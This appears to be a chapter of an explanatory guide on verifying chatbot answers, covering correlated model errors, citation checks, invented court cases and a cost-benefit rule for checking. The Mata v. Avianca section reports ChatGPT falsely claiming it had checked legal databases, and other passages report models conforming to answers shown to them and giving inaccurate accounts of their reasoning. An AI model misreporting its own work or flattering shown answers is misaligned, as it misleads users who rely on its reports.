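Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. Research on shared errors partly supports him. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. An earlier study of 37 models, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that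 every model got wrong, including one on which all 37 chose the same wrong answer.

In the Colombian test, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of these questions, below the best single model at 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, but I think that depends on what the user would do otherwise. The models averaged about 75%, so someone who didn't know which was best would have gained about ten percentage points by following the majority. If 15 sources were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, so shared errors removed more than half of the possible gain.

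Repeating a question to one model can be even less informative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, barely better than its 52% error rate across all the questions. Semantic entropy, which also measures how much a model's answers vary, was more informative on easier factual questions. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a smaller version that reasoned step by step was wrong in only 28% of such cases.

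*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A panel of different models was unanimous but wrong on only six of 198 science problems, or four if two doubtful problems are excluded. In each of those four, the models shared a convention or assumption that didn't fit the problem. Unanimity among good models can therefore be strong evidence, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that is standard in the field, as resonance once was.

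Chatbots from different companies may not give independent answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found that judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. Mixing leading commercial models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information. Chatbots that search can also find the same web page and repeat its error. It is also a bad idea to paste one chatbot's answer into another and ask whether it is right, because *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that models tend to conform to answers they are shown. Asking the second chatbot the original question, without the first answer, avoids that problem.

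Magnus asks why anyone who will consult traditional sources anyway should use a chatbot. One answer is that finding a source often takes longer than reading it. A chatbot that suggests the 1941 engineers' report has saved the user most of the work, even if the user then trusts only the report.

### Three checks on a citation

A citation can fail in three ways, so it needs three checks:

1. Does the source exist?
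2. Does it say what the answer claims it says?
3. Is it good evidence for the point?

The first check, whether the cited source exists, is the easiest. In the Colombian test, an average of 1.6% of citations pointed to provisions that didn't exist, but models differed widely, and the weakest reached 5.8%. For American court cases, the non-profit Free Law Project runs a free lookup that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the lookup doesn't show whether a case supports the claim, which still requires reading the case carefully.

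The second check catches far more errors. In the Colombian test, only 53.2% of the cited provisions supported the claim, and the share ranged from 23.1% for the worst model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also marked the citations, which could have biased the results, but a legal expert and two students who checked a sample agreed with its judgments 91% of the time. The models in this test answered without retrieving documents. Retrieval helps but doesn't solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases.

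News answers have similar problems. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) studied AI assistants' answers with the BBC and found that 31% had serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions), 20% had major accuracy problems, and 45% had at least one significant problem. According to the full BBC/EBU report, the rate of significant sourcing problems was 72% for Google's Gemini and below 25% for every other assistant. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's share of the new study, since the overall figure was 45%. All these figures describe the assistants of 2025.

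There are fewer measurements of the third check. The EBU's 20% includes both invented details and outdated information, which an assistant may have reported correctly from a real page. ASIS International adds that some answers presented opinion or satire as fact. In law, Hicks describes tests by the company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a later court had set aside. The case is real and the brief describes it correctly, but it is no longer valid precedent. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with each decision. Most other fields have nothing as convenient, so a reader has to ask an expert or look for later work that disputes the source.

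### Invented cases in court

The best-known failure of the first check is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York. Two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and in 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000. One of the lawyers had tried to check that the cases were real, but he asked ChatGPT itself, so the check was not independent of the original error. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and found the cases in legal databases, which it could not consult.

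Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. According to the software vendor Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Hicks adds that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the total also includes other kinds of false AI content and a few cases in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The total leaves out every fake that no court noticed, so it is not an exact count of filings with invented cases.

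Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025, and it has since tripled. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research in which the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more, models may be inventing less, and judges may have stopped writing about every instance.

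Courts seem to catch invented cases more easily than misused ones. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises a company's analysis of 3,609 errors in American filings, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations. In the Colombian test, by contrast, real provisions that didn't support the claim outnumbered non-existent ones by about 28 to 1. Part of the difference arises because a model that guesses the number of an article in a statute will usually pick one that exists, while a guessed case name usually won't match a real case. But judges and opponents also need only a quick search to find an invented case, while they have to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the claim, so many misdescriptions probably go unnoticed.

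### When a check is worth making

Nobody can check everything. A check is worth making when

$$p\times L\times d>c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer, $d$ the chance that the check catches the error, and $c$ the cost of the check. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for the deadline for contesting a rent increase. There is a 5% chance that the answer is wrong, missing the deadline would cost 2,000 euros, and a call to a tenants' association would catch 80% of errors. The call is then worth

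$$0.05\times 2000\times 0.8=80\text{ euros}$$

The tenant should check the answer if that takes ten minutes. Paying a lawyer 150 euros to check it would cost more than it saves on average, even if the lawyer caught every error, because the expected loss is only 100 euros.

$p$ is the hardest number to estimate, but a rough range is often enough. If the chance of error is between 1% and 20%, a free ten-minute call is worth between 16 and 320 euros, so it is reasonable either way. The value of $d$ depends heavily on how independent the check is of the original answer. Asking a second chatbot that would catch only a tenth of the first one's errors is worth 10 euros here, although it may feel as thorough as making the call.

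Further checks are worth less. If the association confirms the deadline, the chance that the deadline is wrong falls to about 1%, and another independent check of the same quality is worth about 17 euros. The formula also does not account for checks that make things worse, which can happen when a user consults a bad website and abandons a right answer.

Checking was clearly worthwhile for the lawyers in *Mata*. With a $5,000 fine at stake, looking up a case that had even a 5% chance of being invented was worth nearly $250, and a lookup takes about a minute.

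### Checking the bridge answer

The four sentences of the constructed answer about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge take different amounts of work to check. The date takes a minute. Olson and colleagues confirm the day, and the bridge had opened on 1 July, so "about four months" is also right. A user who has looked this up in a good record knows when the bridge fell, even if the chatbot was guessing.

The sentence about the engineers is a citation, so it needs all three checks. Griggs's reprint of the 1941 report's conclusions settles the first two. The engineers' own report is the best possible evidence of what they wrote, so the user knows that they blamed flexibility for making the oscillations possible. The report alone can't prove that they were right, but that claim has good support because flexibility also matters in later explanations.

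The resonance sentence would pass most of the informal tests, because it is clear and plausible, and several chatbots or old textbooks might repeat it. It fails when the user looks for evidence from outside that tradition. Green and Unruh's comparison of the two rhythms is enough reason to drop resonance, because the vortices would have come off the deck much faster than it twisted. Part of the sentence can stay, because the wind did feed energy into the motion until the deck broke. Flutter explains how a steady wind could do that, but it remains an interpretation, however well supported.

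The last sentence, about comparing the engineering reports, should go as well. If the system displays the pages it opened, the user can see whether it retrieved any reports, but not whether a comparison of them decided the answer, and models' accounts of their own reasoning are often inaccurate. Nothing in the other three sentences depends on it. After these checks, the answer could read:

> The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940, about four months after it opened. The federal engineers who investigated the collapse wrote in 1941 that the bridge's extraordinary flexibility had made its oscillations possible. The leading explanation today is flutter, in which the twisting deck drew energy from a steady wind, though experts still disagree about some details.
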